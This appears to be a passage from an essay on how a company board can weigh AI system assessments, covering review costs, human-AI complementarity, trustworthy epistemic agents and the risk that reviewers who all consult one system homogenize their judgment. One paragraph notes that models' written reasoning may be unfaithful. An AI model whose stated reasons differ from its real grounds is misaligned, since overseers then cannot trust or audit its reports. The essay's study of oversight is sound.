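Suppose the system has a 95% chance of being right about each of the first three claims and a 70% chance of being right about the fourth, with independent errors. The whole assessment then has about a 60% chance of being right. If the reviewer confirms the first three claims, that chance rises to 70%. More checking of those three can't raise it further, so the reviewer should spend any remaining effort on the fourth.

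The reviewer may be able to make part of the fourth claim checkable. If similar tests are weak evidence about other situations, the model might do worse on tests with very different prompts, and the company could run such tests within a week. Good results would weaken the objection but not remove it, since real use will include situations the new tests also miss.

Splitting an assessment into separate claims can make a board overconfident. If the board reads that the reviewer has confirmed three of the system's four claims, it may feel surer of the fourth, even though the system's success at reading records is little evidence that it can weigh them well. The report to the board should therefore list the confirmed claims separately from the one that rests on judgment, and give that claim its own credence.

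### When people and AI systems work together

Researchers call it complementarity when a human and an AI system together do better than either would alone. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) discusses why this is hard to achieve. It cites a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies, which found that human-AI teams often outperformed humans alone but didn't, on average, achieve complementarity. The average effect was negative for prediction tasks and positive for creative tasks such as generating images or text. Assessing the four pages is more like a prediction task, so the board shouldn't assume that the reviewer and the AI system together will outperform the better of the two alone.

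Complementarity is also a weak standard. If a person and an AI system are each right 55% of the time alone and 60% of the time together, they have achieved complementarity, but few boards would want advice that is wrong 40% of the time.

Ferrario and colleagues therefore also measure the size of the gain and what it costs:

gain = the lower of the human's and the AI's error rates − the team's error rate.

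Ferrario and colleagues call complementarity efficient if the gain is greater than λ × cost, where λ is the smallest improvement that an institution will accept for each unit of cost. The review rule is a special case. If an error costs 100 and a review costs 5, λ is 0.01 and the gain must be greater than 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. Reviews that catch 60% of a 90% reliable system's errors cut the error rate from 10% to 4%. If the reviewers alone would make more errors than the system, the gain is 0.06, which is enough. For a 95% reliable system, the gain is only 0.03, which is too small. Ferrario and colleagues want institutions to publish and justify their λ, because a hospital and a classroom may reasonably choose different values.

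Nobody can calculate this gain without knowing the right answers, so the board can't use it to decide what to do about the four pages. Ferrario and colleagues accept that limit and treat past gains as one sign that a team is reliable. They also consider whether the team's methods meet the standards of its field, and how the institution trains its people, monitors errors and handles updates. In one of their examples, a forensic examiner uses a tool that compares voices on recordings. The tool improves her accuracy only slightly, but judges still have reason to accept her laboratory's results because the laboratory uses the tool only in validated conditions and tests its examiners.

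A company that assesses hard-to-check arguments can copy only some of the practices of Clarice's laboratory. It can train reviewers and record which version of the system they used, but it can't keep to validated conditions, because it has none. Good procedures make careless errors less likely, but they protect much less against a mistaken way of weighing evidence that everyone in the company shares.

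### What institutions should require

Ferrario and colleagues ask designers to report how large a team's gain is, how stable it has been and what it takes to achieve. They also ask designers to build in ways to contest a verdict and pass disagreements to someone else, rather than rely mainly on explanations or displays of confidence. Regulators should require monitoring, incident reports and new validation after important updates. They shouldn't make complementarity a legal target, since companies could then aim for any small improvement over a poor starting point.

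Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, cover a wider range of uses. The team, from Google DeepMind and Google Research, is concerned with AI systems that pursue knowledge without sustained human input and influence what other people come to know. It wants such systems to have three properties:

- **Competence:** they should be able to judge evidence and tell established fact from inference, opinion and speculation.
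- **Falsifiability:** they should set out their reasons so that people can audit and rebut them, and state the conditions under which their conclusion would no longer hold.
- **Virtuous behaviour:** they should be truthful, admit the limits of their knowledge and revise their conclusions when the evidence changes.

The second is the most useful to the reviewer, who can ask the AI system what would change its verdict. It might answer that twenty tests with unrelated prompts would. Marchal and colleagues concede that current models' written reasoning may be unfaithful, but the company can check the answer by running the tests and seeing whether the verdict changes.

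They also say that if AI systems come to know more than people in some areas, evaluators will have to judge whether the reasoning is plausible, testable and consistent instead of whether the output is accurate. This may be unavoidable, but like other consistency checks, it is better at exposing bad judges than at identifying good ones.

Marchal and colleagues want institutions to provide secure credentials that identify each AI agent and its version, records of where information came from, and ways to correct errors and obtain redress. They want the public to help decide how much error is acceptable before a system works unsupervised in fields such as medicine or law. They also propose "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of sources that people have vetted. Credentials and records would help the board find out which system produced a verdict and what it had read, but they wouldn't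 show that the verdict was right.

Institutions also depend on people who can still judge arguments for themselves. Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that people who get reliable answers from a model have less reason to understand why the answers are right. If that happened to the company's reviewers, they would catch fewer errors. With a 90% reliable system, a review stops being worth its cost once reviewers catch fewer than half of the errors. The company might then drop reviews as not worth the cost, when they had lost their value because its reviewers had stopped practising.

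### When everyone asks the same system

Marchal and colleagues warn of "epistemic homogenization", in which most people rely on systems with overlapping training data and similar goals, and so come to frame problems and weigh evidence in the same way. This can make a group less reliable even if each member becomes more reliable.

Suppose five reviewers judge an argument separately and the board goes with the majority. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. Now suppose all five consult the same AI system, which is right 90% of the time, and adopt its verdict. Each reviewer is now right more often, but the board is right only 90% of the time, because it is hearing one opinion five times. The board may also be more confident because the vote is unanimous.

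The board can do better by collecting the five verdicts before anyone consults the system and using the system's verdict only when the reviewers split three to two. If the system's errors are independent of the reviewers' errors, the board will be correct about 97% of the time.
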